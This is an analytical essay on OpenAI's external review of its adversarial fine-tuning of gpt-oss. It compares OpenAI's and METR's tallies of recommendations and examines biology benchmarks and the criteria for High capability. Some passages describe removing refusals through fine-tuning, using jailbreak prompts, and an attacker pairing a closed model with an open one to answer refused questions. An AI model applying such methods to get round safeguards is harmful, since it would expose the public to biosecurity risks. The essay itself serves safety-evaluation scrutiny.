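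If 9 of the 11 accepted recommendations were urgent, OpenAI accepted 75% of the urgent recommendations (9 of 12) and 20% of the rest (2 of 10). With a release approaching, that is roughly what a reviewer would want, and the overall acceptance rate of one half understates how closely OpenAI followed the reviewers' priorities. The total of 12 urgent recommendations is hard to reconcile with METR's account, though. METR marked six of its own recommendations as urgent, and the other reviewers made only five in total, so at most 11 could have been urgent.

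OpenAI says "acted on" includes clarifying edits to the paper, new analyses and better reporting, so a rewritten sentence counts the same in the total as a newly built benchmark.

### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI sorts the accepted recommendations into three groups. The group on the threat model and risk categories has two entries, one of which concerns attackers. In response to that one, OpenAI says it added language to the paper about the computing power, machine-learning expertise and data that a "low-resource" actor would have. It left estimates of future costs for follow-up, although its summary says it clarified the costs of adversarial fine-tuning. "Low-resource" is relative here, since the attacker in the paper can spend seven figures on computing.

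In the entry on criteria, OpenAI says it clarified how it decides whether a model is High, and kept ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, as a required part of the assessment. METR disputes that OpenAI made the criteria clear. OpenAI also reran o3 on ProtocolQA with protocol-sharing sites blocked. gpt-oss was being compared with o3, so if o3 had found some answers on the web, its inflated score would have made gpt-oss look further behind than it was.

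The largest group concerns the completeness and reliability of the tests:

- **ProtocolQA checks.** OpenAI checked that the model never refused a question, so that refusals could not explain its low score. It also added training data on debugging protocols, and TroubleshootingBench as a new test.
- **Repeated attempts.** OpenAI added plots for biology and cybersecurity showing how scores change as the model gets more tries. These help a reader judge whether a patient attacker could get much more out of the model.
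- **Virology.** OpenAI ran text-only versions of its virology troubleshooting test. It also says it ran the final 322-question version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and reported human baselines. The paper gives results for a text-only subset of 101 questions, and OpenAI doesn't explain how the two numbers fit together.
- **Expert baselines.** OpenAI says it specified who the human experts were and how it calculated their scores. Some confusion remained, because the model card and the paper still describe ProtocolQA's 54% baseline in different ways.
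- **Refusals.** OpenAI says it separated failures caused by refusing from other failures, and reported refusal rates before and after "naughtification", apparently its in-house word for training refusals away.

The last group covers the experimental set-up. OpenAI tested its best-of-K sampling of next actions on the hacking challenges and trained the model on data resembling ProtocolQA. It also consulted its researchers about the best hyperparameters (the settings that control training) and changed them "when necessary".

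Two of these descriptions are weaker than they first appear. OpenAI says it tested the ProtocolQA-like data "to confirm no harmful uplift", but a worst-case experiment should try to produce as much uplift as possible and then measure it. This may be careless wording, since Wallace and colleagues describe building the data to improve the model's protocol debugging. The hyperparameter check was internal. An outside reviewer had presumably worried that OpenAI was undertraining the model, and OpenAI asked its own staff whether it was. They were probably the best-qualified people to ask, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it changed any settings as a result, or which ones.

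The three groups contain ten entries, but OpenAI counts eleven recommendations. It may have merged two recommendations into one entry, perhaps for the virology work or for the criteria and ProtocolQA, or it may have left one out. The summary mentions clarifying what each test can show and reporting success rates on individual tasks, but neither has its own entry in the appendix.

### Wording, reporting and experiments

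Because the tally gives every change equal weight, it helps to sort the ten entries by what OpenAI says it actually did:

| Kind of change | Accepted entries |
|---|---|
| Wording | Assumptions about attackers; criteria for High and the role of ProtocolQA (plus the o3 rerun) |
| Reporting | Expert baselines; refusal rates; plots of repeated attempts |
| Experiments | ProtocolQA checks and TroubleshootingBench; virology tests; best-of-K sampling for hacking; training data resembling ProtocolQA; fine-tuning settings |

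Some of these classifications are debatable. The plots probably required extra runs, and the fine-tuning settings count as experiments only if OpenAI changed some of them. Still, about half of the entries involved running or training a model, which is a better record than editorial fixes alone would be.

Of the experimental changes, better training data, better settings and best-of-K sampling could all have raised the model's scores and made it look more dangerous. TroubleshootingBench and the o3 rerun made the measurements more trustworthy, whether scores rose or fell. OpenAI cites extra training data in both entries on protocol debugging, so the same work may be counted twice among the eleven.

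OpenAI doesn't give before-and-after scores in the appendix, so readers can't tell how much each change mattered. It also doesn't say which of the accepted changes it had already planned. If it would have built TroubleshootingBench anyway, the reviewers contributed less than the list suggests.

### The refusal to use best-of-N everywhere

OpenAI explains why it declined three urgent recommendations. One was to apply best-of-N scaffolding to all the evaluations. In best-of-N, the model answers a question N times and a judge, usually another language model, chooses the best answer. OpenAI replied that it had already done some scaffolding experiments elsewhere and expected "limited" further gains from rerunning everything.

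The small gains from extra methods in the hacking tests, and the failure of majority voting on Tacit Knowledge, give that expectation some support.

But a majority vote is a poor substitute for best-of-N. Suppose the model gives the right answer in three attempts out of ten and the same wrong answer in six. With enough attempts, a majority vote will give the wrong answer. A judge who recognises the right answer needs it to appear only once, and if the attempts are independent, it appears at least once in about 97% of sets of ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Real judges are worse than this, and one that knows no more biology than the model may add very little. Majority-vote results don't measure how good a judge would be.

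The vote also covered only a multiple-choice test. OpenAI's biology argument depends most on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which ask for short written answers. Wallace and colleagues list best-of-N with a language-model judge among the methods that "could help boost performance". In the model card, OpenAI gives its usual caution that the hacking scores are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could "substantially increase" them. That caution fits awkwardly with OpenAI's decision to decline more scaffolding because it expected small gains.

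Best-of-N probably wouldn't have changed the finding. If the unofficial scores for the retrained model are about right, it would have had to add about 14 points on ProtocolQA to reach the median expert and about 11 on TroubleshootingBench to reach the threshold. Those are big gains compared with any OpenAI got from its other methods. But the two tests total only 160 questions, so ten attempts at each question would have meant 1,600 answers plus the judging. OpenAI rejected full reruns of every evaluation as poor value, which is fair, but that doesn't explain why it didn't run best-of-N on just these two tests, which mattered most.

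### The refusal to drop ProtocolQA

Another urgent recommendation was to remove ProtocolQA from the thresholds, because it only imperfectly covers the real risk of troubleshooting help. OpenAI accepted that the test has limitations but called it a "unique safety signal" and said removing it would leave a major gap. The company added that broader changes to its criteria were "out of scope for this release".

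Dropping ProtocolQA could have made OpenAI's assessment stricter, because the models were failing that test and the case that o3 was below High relied heavily on it. The retrained gpt-oss was in a similar position. Without ProtocolQA, it would have fallen short of the experts on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, TroubleshootingBench, apart from missing the 80% baseline for the experts' most common answers on Tacit Knowledge. If the reviewer was right that ProtocolQA is a flawed measure of the danger, OpenAI was too reassured by low scores on it.

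OpenAI also overstates the case in calling ProtocolQA's signal "unique". In its list of accepted changes, it describes the new TroubleshootingBench as similar to ProtocolQA but free of contamination. So by the time of the release, OpenAI had a second test of much the same skill, with questions a model was less likely to have seen. Keeping ProtocolQA was still reasonable, because it has about twice as many questions and a larger group of human experts, and two tests of an important skill are better than one.

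The appeal to scope is harder to assess. OpenAI had some reason to leave its danger criteria alone, since changing them a few weeks before a launch could look like fitting them to the model. But it did adjust its tests for this release, adding TroubleshootingBench and setting a new indicative threshold for it. OpenAI also defined the scope of the review itself, and for METR that scope left out the validity of the thresholds. At least one reviewer nevertheless thought that the make-up of the thresholds needed urgent attention. OpenAI doesn't say in the appendix whether it would return to the question after the release, when the objection about timing would no longer apply.

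The accepted and declined lists also contain opposing recommendations about ProtocolQA. OpenAI accepted a recommendation that included keeping the test and declined one to drop it. If reviewers disagreed with one another, OpenAI could not have accepted all their recommendations.

### The refusal to combine open and closed models

The remaining urgent recommendation concerned refusals. OpenAI's summary of it is very brief, but the proposal seems to have been to score a closed model with its refusals counted as zero, then fill in the refused questions with answers from a model that doesn't refuse. This would imitate an attacker who uses the stronger closed model when it answers and gpt-oss when it refuses.

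If a closed model refuses 40 questions on a hypothetical 100-question test and gets 30 of the other 60 right, it scores 30%. If gpt-oss gets 10 of the 40 refused questions right, an attacker using both models scores 40%, 10 points more. An ordinary comparison of the two models' scores could miss this gain. The paper's biology comparison uses a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, which assumes that an attacker can already get round o3's refusals. If that is often hard in practice, gpt-oss adds more than the comparison suggests.

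OpenAI declined because its past testing had found that closed models did not refuse the harmless stand-in tasks, "except Gryphon", the long-form biorisk questions written with Gryphon Scientific. When there are no refusals to fill in, the combined score is the same as the closed model's own. This reasoning is correct, and figures from Wallace and colleagues support it. In their tests, o3 refused only 0.7% of the time on the hacking tasks, and their safety-trained model refused substantially on only one of the four main biology tests, the Gryphon questions.

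The exception is the Gryphon questions, which are the closest of these tests to what a malicious user would ask. They also cover areas where an open model could fill gaps left by a closed one. They aren't harmless stand-ins, so they fall outside OpenAI's argument that results on such stand-ins are weak evidence about real malicious tasks. OpenAI already had the retrained gpt-oss's score on these questions, so most of the work was done.

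The result might not have mattered much for the decision about gpt-oss. The rival open models roughly matched gpt-oss on those questions once OpenAI used jailbreak prompts (wording designed to get past refusals), so an attacker could have filled the same gaps with one of them. The calculation would have been more useful for estimating what open models as a group add to closed ones, a question OpenAI will face again with any later open release.

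### Eight recommendations with no description

OpenAI did not act on 11 of the 22 recommendations. It explains why for 3 of them, but for the other 8 it publishes neither the request nor a reason. None of those 8 was urgent, because the 3 it explains include every urgent recommendation it declined. The web edition of the OpenAI model card repeats these lists and adds nothing about the 8.

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a blog post about its work with outside assessors, OpenAI says it recorded which recommendations it adopted and "provided rationales for those we did not adopt". That may well be true of what it told the reviewers, since METR says it received OpenAI's reasons for declining recommendations. The public model card, however, gives reasons for 3 of the 11 that OpenAI declined.

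Even a bare list of the other recommendations' topics would have helped, because readers can't tell whether the eight were small improvements to graphs or additional tests that would have taken too long. OpenAI may have had good reasons to leave them out, since some may have been trivial and a detailed suggestion for making the model more dangerous could help an attacker. But it described the urgent ones safely in a sentence or two each. The urgency labels are only partly reassuring, because OpenAI does not publish what the reviewers understood "high urgency" to mean.

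OpenAI also doesn't attribute any recommendation to a named reviewer or print anyone's original wording, so its paraphrases are hard to check. For example, Daniel Kang's own research favours teams of AI agents for hacking, while OpenAI reports testing best-of-K sampling, a much more modest change. If Kang asked for teams of agents and OpenAI counted best-of-K as a response, it accepted his recommendation only partly, at best. Readers can't tell from the card whether he asked for them.

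The reviewers may not have been free to fill these gaps. In the same post, OpenAI prints excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. These agreements let an assessor publish research only after OpenAI approves it in writing, and they define the assessor's work product as confidential information. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so the contracts for this review may have differed, but METR did need OpenAI's approval for its account. The public will therefore probably see a full list of the recommendations only if OpenAI chooses to release one.

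### Whether the experts "validated" the method

OpenAI says it engaged the three experts to "independently review and validate" its fine-tuning method. OpenAI used the method to estimate the most that a capable attacker could get out of gpt-oss, so validating it would mean showing that it does this. The reviewers would have needed a way to find out whether a different approach produced a more dangerous model, or at least to examine the final results and conclude that they were near the limit. The draft and the o4-mini results they had were enough to find weaknesses in a plan, and they evidently found quite a few.

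OpenAI does not report any reviewer's overall verdict on the method. Its section on the review gives the number of recommendations and its responses to them. SecureBio's findings appear elsewhere in the card and concern how the retrained model performed. It is therefore unclear whether a reviewer whose urgent request OpenAI declined still thought the method sound.

In the later blog post, OpenAI says it asked the assessors to examine its work rather than repeat it because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for large-scale adversarial fine-tuning. This is a good reason not to expect METR to run its own version of the experiment in a few weeks, but a weaker one for not showing reviewers the final gpt-oss transcripts, which they could read without that infrastructure.

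The post also makes the review sound more conclusive than the model card does. OpenAI writes that it was more productive to focus the assessors on "confirmation of the claims", and that they highlighted gaps relevant to the decision, which the feedback process then "addressed". But by its own count, OpenAI did not implement 3 of the 12 urgent recommendations. It could reasonably argue that it addressed those three by considering them and giving reasons, but few readers would understand "addressed" that way.

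The reviewers worked outside OpenAI and were free to criticise the method within the scope OpenAI gave them. OpenAI chose the materials, decided which recommendations to follow, and wrote the public summary of them, so the reviewers were independent only in the advice they gave. OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors payment or other compensation, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the result. It doesn't say who accepted compensation in this case.

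## METR's own account of its review

METR published its account on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after OpenAI released the models. It describes six of METR's 17 recommendations and gives a verdict on each, so readers can check part of OpenAI's summary against a reviewer's version. The two accounts mostly agree but differ on whether OpenAI ever explained how it decides that a model has reached High capability.

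### Seventeen recommendations in four categories

METR made seven recommendations about elicitation, six for additional evaluations and benchmarks, one for a mitigation, and three requests for other information. It then counted how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Category | Urgent recommendations implemented | All recommendations implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
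| Mitigations | none marked urgent | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total (arithmetic) | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

METR also says that OpenAI indicated in its model card that it had incorporated 9 of the 17 recommendations, one more than METR's table adds up to. The extra one is most likely the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR calls partially addressed and doesn't count. But the card gives no separate figure for METR. It mentions nine only as the number of urgent recommendations, from all the reviewers combined, that OpenAI acted on. METR may have learned the figure privately, since OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had adopted, or METR may have misread the card.

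OpenAI implemented five of METR's six urgent recommendations but only three of the other eleven. It adopted only one of the five new tests that METR proposed but did not mark as urgent, perhaps because good tests take a long time to make. METR describes the eleven less urgent recommendations only by category and does not say what the rejected tests were.

METR used the elicitation category broadly, so the figure of 5 out of 7 does not mean five new ways of drawing dangerous abilities out of the model. Its four urgent elicitation items include requests to state what resources an attacker would have and to provide data on refusals. OpenAI could meet both largely through better reporting. Only one of the four called for different training.

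### The six urgent requests

METR's verdicts on its urgent recommendations were as follows:

| What METR asked for | What METR says OpenAI did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More robustness checks on ProtocolQA | Fixed problems that had inflated scores, then reran all the models | Implemented |
| Fine-tuning on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors | Implemented |
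| Plots of how biology and hacking scores change with more computing at test time | Provided them for one test | Implemented |
| Clear assumptions about the computing power, expertise and data of low-resource attackers | Defined its threat model in the paper | Implemented |
| Refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, with refusals separated from lack of ability | Published graphs for a model with only its refusals removed, and described that training | Implemented |
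| Clear criteria for High capability, with reasons for them and for including ProtocolQA | Described a holistic process, and said what ProtocolQA adds to the other tests | Partially addressed |

Each of the six recommendations matches an entry in OpenAI's list of those it accepted, so OpenAI's paraphrases look broadly fair. METR's version clarifies OpenAI's odd phrase about testing new training data "to confirm no harmful uplift". METR listed its request for that data under elicitation, so it evidently wanted OpenAI to try to raise the score.

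The reviewers also seem less divided over ProtocolQA in METR's wording than in OpenAI's lists. METR had asked OpenAI to justify including the test, which is compatible with another reviewer's view that it should be removed.

OpenAI and METR give different accounts of the work on ProtocolQA. METR points to the corrected version of the test and the reruns. OpenAI's entry on robustness checks mentions a check for refusals, extra training data and the new TroubleshootingBench. METR mentions that benchmark only in a footnote about o3's score and does not claim it as a response to its advice. The correction was worth making, but it presumably lowered scores on the test where the models already looked weakest, giving METR more reason to ask how much depended on that test.

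METR had asked for plots for both biology and hacking. It counts this request as implemented, though it credits OpenAI with plots for only one test. This gives OpenAI too little credit, because Wallace and colleagues also published hacking plots. But METR was lenient about biology, where the only plot covers Tacit Knowledge. METR had said that ProtocolQA seemed especially important, and a similar plot for that test would have been more useful for judging whether gpt-oss was close to the experts.

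METR's verdict on refusals is also generous. It asked for refusal rates and a breakdown of failures, but the evidence it cites is mostly graphs of test scores. A reader can estimate how many points the released model lost by refusing if they compare it with the version changed only to stop it refusing. This works well for the long-form biorisk questions, the only one of the four main biology tests where refusals had much effect.

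METR based these verdicts largely on the published paper and does not report inspecting the new training data or the transcripts of gpt-oss. "Implemented" therefore means that OpenAI described the work well enough to satisfy METR. The verdict also does not establish that METR had the idea first. Wallace and colleagues may have reached the same conclusion independently, because their early experiments had already shown that the model was weak at debugging protocols.

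### The dispute over criteria for High capability

METR asked what result would lead OpenAI to call a model High, for example which expert baselines the model would have to exceed. It asked this partly because ProtocolQA alone seemed to be keeping o3 below High, so OpenAI needed a good reason to rely on that test.

The choice of rule could also have changed whether gpt-oss counted as High. Of the five biology tests that OpenAI reports in the model card, the retrained model beat at least one human baseline on three and fell short on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. It would have been High under a rule that a model must beat such a baseline on most tests, but not under a rule that it must do so on every test, or on the two protocol tests in particular. OpenAI's conclusion is consistent with the stricter rules, and there is a decent case for giving laboratory troubleshooting extra weight.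 But OpenAI has not said which rule it follows, if any.

METR found OpenAI's answer in the fine-tuning paper, which refers to "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". METR acknowledges that this is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which also leaves the determination to overall judgement.

The quotation does not quite answer METR's question, however. Wallace and colleagues were writing about "the risk level posed by the gpt-oss release", and the risk of a release depends on its safeguards. High capability is a narrower matter, and under the framework it determines what safeguards a model needs. If safeguards also counted towards the High capability label, a very capable model could avoid it by being well protected. OpenAI probably did not mean that safeguards should count, but publishing a criterion would have removed the doubt.

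According to METR, OpenAI said it included ProtocolQA because the test measured the ability to detect errors, which OpenAI's other benchmarks could not measure. METR therefore counts the recommendation as partially addressed.

METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry, but did not tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them, or how it had pre-registered them.

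Scientists who pre-register a study record what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they collect any data. The practice is most familiar from clinical trials. The plan usually goes in a public registry that dates the entry, so anyone can later compare it with the published study. Without such a record, researchers can look at the results first and then pick the standard that gives the answer they wanted, sometimes without realising it. A company testing its own model shortly before a launch has an incentive to do the same.

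If OpenAI privately wrote down its thresholds before the scores came in, its researchers would have found it harder to argue for looser ones afterwards, at least in front of colleagues who had seen the record. But outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that the record came before the results and that the company followed it. Outsiders also don't know how the thresholds fit with a holistic process. They may be pass marks for individual tests, in which case OpenAI still has to decide how many passes make a model High. If they are a rule for the whole category, the process is less holistic than OpenAI says.

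METR reports no reason why OpenAI withheld the thresholds. Confidentiality would be a weak reason, because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had already shown it non-public details of the data used to make a model more dangerous. Those details would surely be more useful to an attacker than the thresholds.

METR recognises that pre-registration is difficult to do well here. It says a developer would ideally publish defined thresholds and not update them for each new model, but this is hard when the developer adds a new test, as OpenAI did with TroubleshootingBench. As a compromise, METR suggests that developers update their concrete thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

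For gpt-oss, OpenAI could have told METR that the pass mark on TroubleshootingBench would be the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It could then have sent METR the resulting figure once the experts had taken the test, before testing the models. This would have taken almost no effort, but it would have set the mark for only one test, and OpenAI would still have needed to explain how it combines the tests.

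OpenAI has a reasonable case against a rigid rule. Its tests are rough proxies, so a formula could label a harmless model High because of one bad benchmark, or clear a dangerous model that happened to do poorly on the chosen tests. METR's compromise allows for this. A developer could revise its thresholds whenever it learned something new, as long as it did so before the relevant test, and could depart from them after seeing the results if it explained why. METR's remaining request is modest. It hopes that OpenAI will make its risk thresholds "available for external scrutiny".

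### Reconciling the two tallies

OpenAI's totals cover all the reviewers, and METR's cover only its own recommendations. Subtracting one from the other should give the figures for everyone else:

| | All reviewers, according to OpenAI | METR, according to METR | Everyone else (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| Acted on | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Marked high urgency | 12 | 6 | 6 |
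| High urgency and acted on | 9 | 6 | 3 |

For METR, the table uses the 9 that METR attributes to OpenAI, and counts the partially addressed request as acted on.

The last column is impossible, because five recommendations can't include six urgent ones and two accepted recommendations can't include three. Both figures are one too high, which a single shared recommendation would explain.

Suppose METR made a recommendation without marking it urgent, and another reviewer made the same recommendation and did mark it urgent. OpenAI would count it once in the 22, and also among the 12 urgent ones. METR would leave it out of its six. If OpenAI also acted on it, every number fits:

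- The 12 urgent recommendations are METR's six, the shared one, and all five that came only from other reviewers.
- The 9 urgent recommendations that OpenAI acted on are METR's six, the shared one, and two of those five.
- The 3 urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined are the rest of the five.
- The 8 less urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined without describing are all METR's.

On this reading, METR's table shows that four of the eight undescribed refusals were of requests for additional evaluations, which matter more than requests for clearer graphs. Of the other four requests, two were about elicitation, one was for a mitigation and one was for information.

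METR's list also helps explain why OpenAI counts 11 accepted recommendations but lists ten entries. Six entries match METR's urgent requests, so the other four, which cover virology tests, expert baselines, best-of-K sampling and fine-tuning settings, would have to account for five recommendations. The virology entry is a better candidate for combining two recommendations than the entry on the criteria and ProtocolQA, because it describes work on two different tests. The criteria and ProtocolQA entry probably covers only one, since METR presents them as a single request.

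No source confirms any of this. Two or more shared recommendations could also fit the totals, and then some of the eight might belong to someone else. OpenAI may have miscounted, or METR's figure of 9 may be wrong, in which case the subtraction fails.

None of the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined matches any of METR's six. If OpenAI reported the urgency labels correctly, other reviewers must have marked those three as urgent, whether or not the subtraction is right. METR therefore did better than the others on the requests that mattered most to it. If a single shared recommendation is the right explanation, OpenAI acted at least partly on all six of METR's urgent requests but on only three of the six that other reviewers marked urgent. METR's fairly satisfied account doesn't reliably show how the others felt about the review.

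### OpenAI's approval and the passage METR removed

METR says it made one material edit after OpenAI reviewed the post, but did not change its conclusions or takeaways. METR had originally mentioned differences between the published fine-tuning paper and an earlier draft when discussing how OpenAI followed up on the request for clear criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential.

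The cut therefore removed material about the one urgent request that METR considered unresolved. The missing comparison could have shown that OpenAI improved its explanation of the criteria after METR's advice, if the draft said less about them than the final paper, or that OpenAI took something out, if the draft said more. METR's assurance about its conclusions suggests that the passage supported a point that is still in the post, but readers have to trust METR on that.

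METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, but it still says that OpenAI has not published clear criteria and did not share its thresholds. It also discloses that it removed something at OpenAI's request. A reviewer who needs a company's permission to publish may also soften a text before submitting it. METR gives no sign of having done so, but it depends on OpenAI for access to models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

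Similar conditions applied to METR's evaluations of other OpenAI models. In November 2025, METR attached a similar notice to its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, explaining that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval because METR had received sensitive information. METR (2026) used the same wording in June for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### SecureBio and Daniel Kang

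Neither SecureBio nor Daniel Kang appears to have published what they recommended or how OpenAI responded. The only information about their part in the review comes from OpenAI's summary and the subtraction above.

SecureBio has since been more public about its work for AI companies. In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio says it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's when disclosure is appropriate, to avoid its findings "being taken out of context". Developers see the report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they may not cut results to hide unfavourable findings. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as examples of its work and does not mention gpt-oss. The policy concerns assessments of models, so it might not cover advice on a company's methods. It seems to fit SecureBio's tests of the retrained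 gpt-oss, but SecureBio may have adopted it after that work.

Readers have only OpenAI's description of SecureBio's findings on the retrained gpt-oss. The GPT-5.5 report gives an idea of what is missing. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of that model in April 2026 and published its scores, refusal rates and overall judgement. It concluded that the model's potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

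The same report helps explain why OpenAI gives two lengths for the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 and 101 questions. SecureBio describes the 322 questions as the full test, which includes images, and reports a text-only subset separately. The 101 questions are presumably the ones without images.

SecureBio and Kang are also the most likely sources of the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined. OpenAI has published its reasons, but whoever made the recommendations has not said whether those reasons were convincing.

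## What the published documents show about reviewer influence

OpenAI and METR both say that the reviewers' advice changed the tests. Readers can check part of this by looking for the requested changes in the paper and the model card, which OpenAI finished after receiving the advice. These documents can confirm that OpenAI made a change, but they rarely show that it did so because of a reviewer.

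It also matters what kind of thing changed. The reviewers might have influenced:

- the wording of the paper and the card;
- the experiments OpenAI ran;
- the scores that came out of them;
- the determination that gpt-oss-120b was below High capability;
- the decision to release the model.

A reviewer's request could lead OpenAI to run a new experiment that leaves the scores the same, or one that changes the scores but not OpenAI's determination.

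### Looking for the edits in the text

In its November 2025 post on outside testing, OpenAI wrote that it had recorded the adopted recommendations in both the paper and the model card, but only the card lists them. Wallace and colleagues name METR and Daniel Kang as sources of feedback only in their acknowledgments, where they also thank two colleagues for coordinating that feedback. They mention SecureBio in the main text, but as a partner in testing the model. Readers who want to find the reviewers' influence on the paper have to compare its passages with the recommendations one at a time.

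METR wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions about the attacker's computing power, machine-learning expertise and access to data, and one paragraph of the paper covers all three. The request probably shaped that paragraph, though any careful description of an attacker would include much the same information. The paragraph doesn't use the term "low-resource", so few readers would guess that it addresses a question about attackers with limited resources.

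The edit on ProtocolQA is much harder to find. In the card's appendix, OpenAI says it "explicitly retained ProtocolQA as a required component" of its assessment and edited the paper to match. But in the paper's biology section, Wallace and colleagues present ProtocolQA as one of four benchmarks and don't say that it is required or counts for more than the others. They also leave out the reason OpenAI gave METR for including the test, which was that no other benchmark measured the ability to detect errors.

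The expert baselines are still confusing, although OpenAI says it acted on a request to explain how it calculated them. OpenAI calls the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA the experts' consensus, while Wallace and colleagues call it the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The 80th percentile is more likely, because the experts wrote short answers and there was no obvious most common answer to count as a consensus. Among nineteen experts, that is roughly the fourth- or fifth-best score.

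On a smaller point, OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the 36.4% threshold on TroubleshootingBench. If each of the 52 questions is marked right or wrong, nobody who answers them all can score exactly 36.4%, since 18 correct answers make 34.6% and 19 make 36.5%. OpenAI may have averaged between two experts' scores, given partial credit, or let experts skip questions, any of which would be acceptable.

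The mismatch between the paper and the model card doesn't change how gpt-oss compares with the experts, but it suggests that nobody checked one against the other after OpenAI agreed to make the baselines clearer. The reviewers probably couldn't have caught it, because OpenAI lists a draft of the paper among the material it gave them, but not a draft of the card.

### The confidential draft and the public versions

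Comparing the draft the reviewers read with the final paper would best show how they affected its wording. OpenAI treats that draft as confidential, so it had METR remove a reference to the differences. OpenAI published the paper on release day and a revised version on 13 August 2025. Both came after the review, so comparing them would show only what changed after the launch.

Wallace and colleagues consulted the hacking-competition sites in mid-May, but their references give 1 August as the access date for Cybench, the public set of challenges they used to decide when to stop training. They were apparently still working on the text four days before publication, which left time to include reviewers' advice about wording. The access date doesn't establish when they ran the experiment.

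Another version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. In its abstract, Wallace and colleagues kept every finding from the August version word for word and changed two phrases. They changed the risks of "releasing gpt-oss" to the risks of "the OpenAI gpt-oss model", and they replaced the statement that the results contributed to "our decision to release the model" with one about limited new harm.

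Both edits seem more likely to have been made for anonymity than because of second thoughts about the release, especially as the findings are unchanged. The conference hides authors' names from its reviewers, and the phrase "our decision to release" gpt-oss would identify the writers as OpenAI staff. An outsider would naturally call it "the OpenAI gpt-oss model". Still, anyone who reads only the conference abstract will miss OpenAI's clearest statement that the tests affected the decision to release the model.

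OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Under one of them, most information stops being confidential two years after disclosure, unless it is a trade secret. If the gpt-oss reviewers signed similar terms, they might be able to discuss the draft starting around mid-2027. But another excerpt has no time limit, and OpenAI doesn't say which terms applied to this review.

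### Three changes related to ProtocolQA

METR focused on ProtocolQA because it was the only biology test on which o3, a model close to OpenAI's High threshold, had scored below the experts. So a flaw in the test could have affected o3's status relative to that threshold, and therefore the conclusion about gpt-oss.

Three published accounts differ slightly on why OpenAI built its training data with planted errors. Wallace and colleagues say "initial experiments" had shown that the model trailed experts most at debugging protocols, and they don't mention reviewers. In the model card, OpenAI lists extra data on protocol debugging among its responses to the review. METR treats the planted-error data as the answer to its own request for training data more like ProtocolQA.

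These accounts are compatible. METR had a detailed description of the training data when it made the request, and it would have had little reason to ask if that description had already included a large set of protocols with planted errors. So OpenAI probably added the set, or greatly enlarged it, after hearing from METR. But the "initial experiments" may have been the o4-mini runs METR was reading about, in which case the researchers and the reviewers noticed the same weakness in the same results.

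OpenAI also writes that it added "more" data of this kind, which suggests that it already had some. Two of the public sets in the paper's list of training data are related to ProtocolQA. BioLP-bench concerns understanding of laboratory protocols, and the other set consists of cloning problems from LAB-Bench, which also includes ProtocolQA. METR's request probably affected how much of this data OpenAI used, or how soon, but is less likely to have given the researchers the idea.

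Only METR says that the earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance and that OpenAI reran all the models on the corrected one. In the card, OpenAI mentions rerunning only o3, with certain websites blocked, "to ensure consistency". In OpenAI's paper, Wallace and colleagues describe blocking protocol sites as an ordinary precaution against cheating. METR doesn't say how much too high the old scores were, or whether web access was the only cause.

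The correction lowered scores on the test where o3 trailed the experts, which supported OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was not at expert level. OpenAI was right to make the correction, but this is not a case of outsiders making the assessment tougher on the model.

Even a small overestimate could have mattered. The unofficial summary of the paper puts o3 at 39.2% on ProtocolQA. If that score is about right, o3 would have needed about three more correct answers out of 108 to match the median expert's 42%, and about 16 more to reach the 54% baseline. OpenAI doesn't say which baseline is decisive, so outsiders can't tell whether the correction was minor or the reason o3 stayed below the standard.

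TroubleshootingBench, the new test with unpublished protocols, is the largest piece of work that OpenAI credits to the review. It is also the hardest to explain as a response to the review, because OpenAI would have had to recruit scientists, collect and vet their protocols, have twelve other specialists answer the questions, and run the test on all the models within the limit of 14 business days.

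This would have been possible with enough money and organisation. At ten minutes a question, one specialist could answer all 52 in under nine hours, and the twelve could work at the same time. OpenAI had already recruited 19 scientists for ProtocolQA, so it had some way of finding such people. The limit also applied to what reviewers could recommend. OpenAI may have had longer because it postponed the release.

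METR had asked for robustness checks, and it credits OpenAI with correcting the old test rather than building a new one. A complete benchmark written by experts would be a lot to produce in response with the launch a few weeks away, so it seems more likely that OpenAI had already started or planned TroubleshootingBench, and that the review at most sped it up. This can't be confirmed, because OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues, and METR do not say when the work began, and OpenAI's statement that it "implemented" the test could mean that it built the test or that it started using it.

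On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss outperformed the rival open models, which was the least convenient result for the release. If the reviewers prompted the test, they deserve some credit for the paper's concession that the release may add a small amount of biological capability.

### Scaling plots and virology questions

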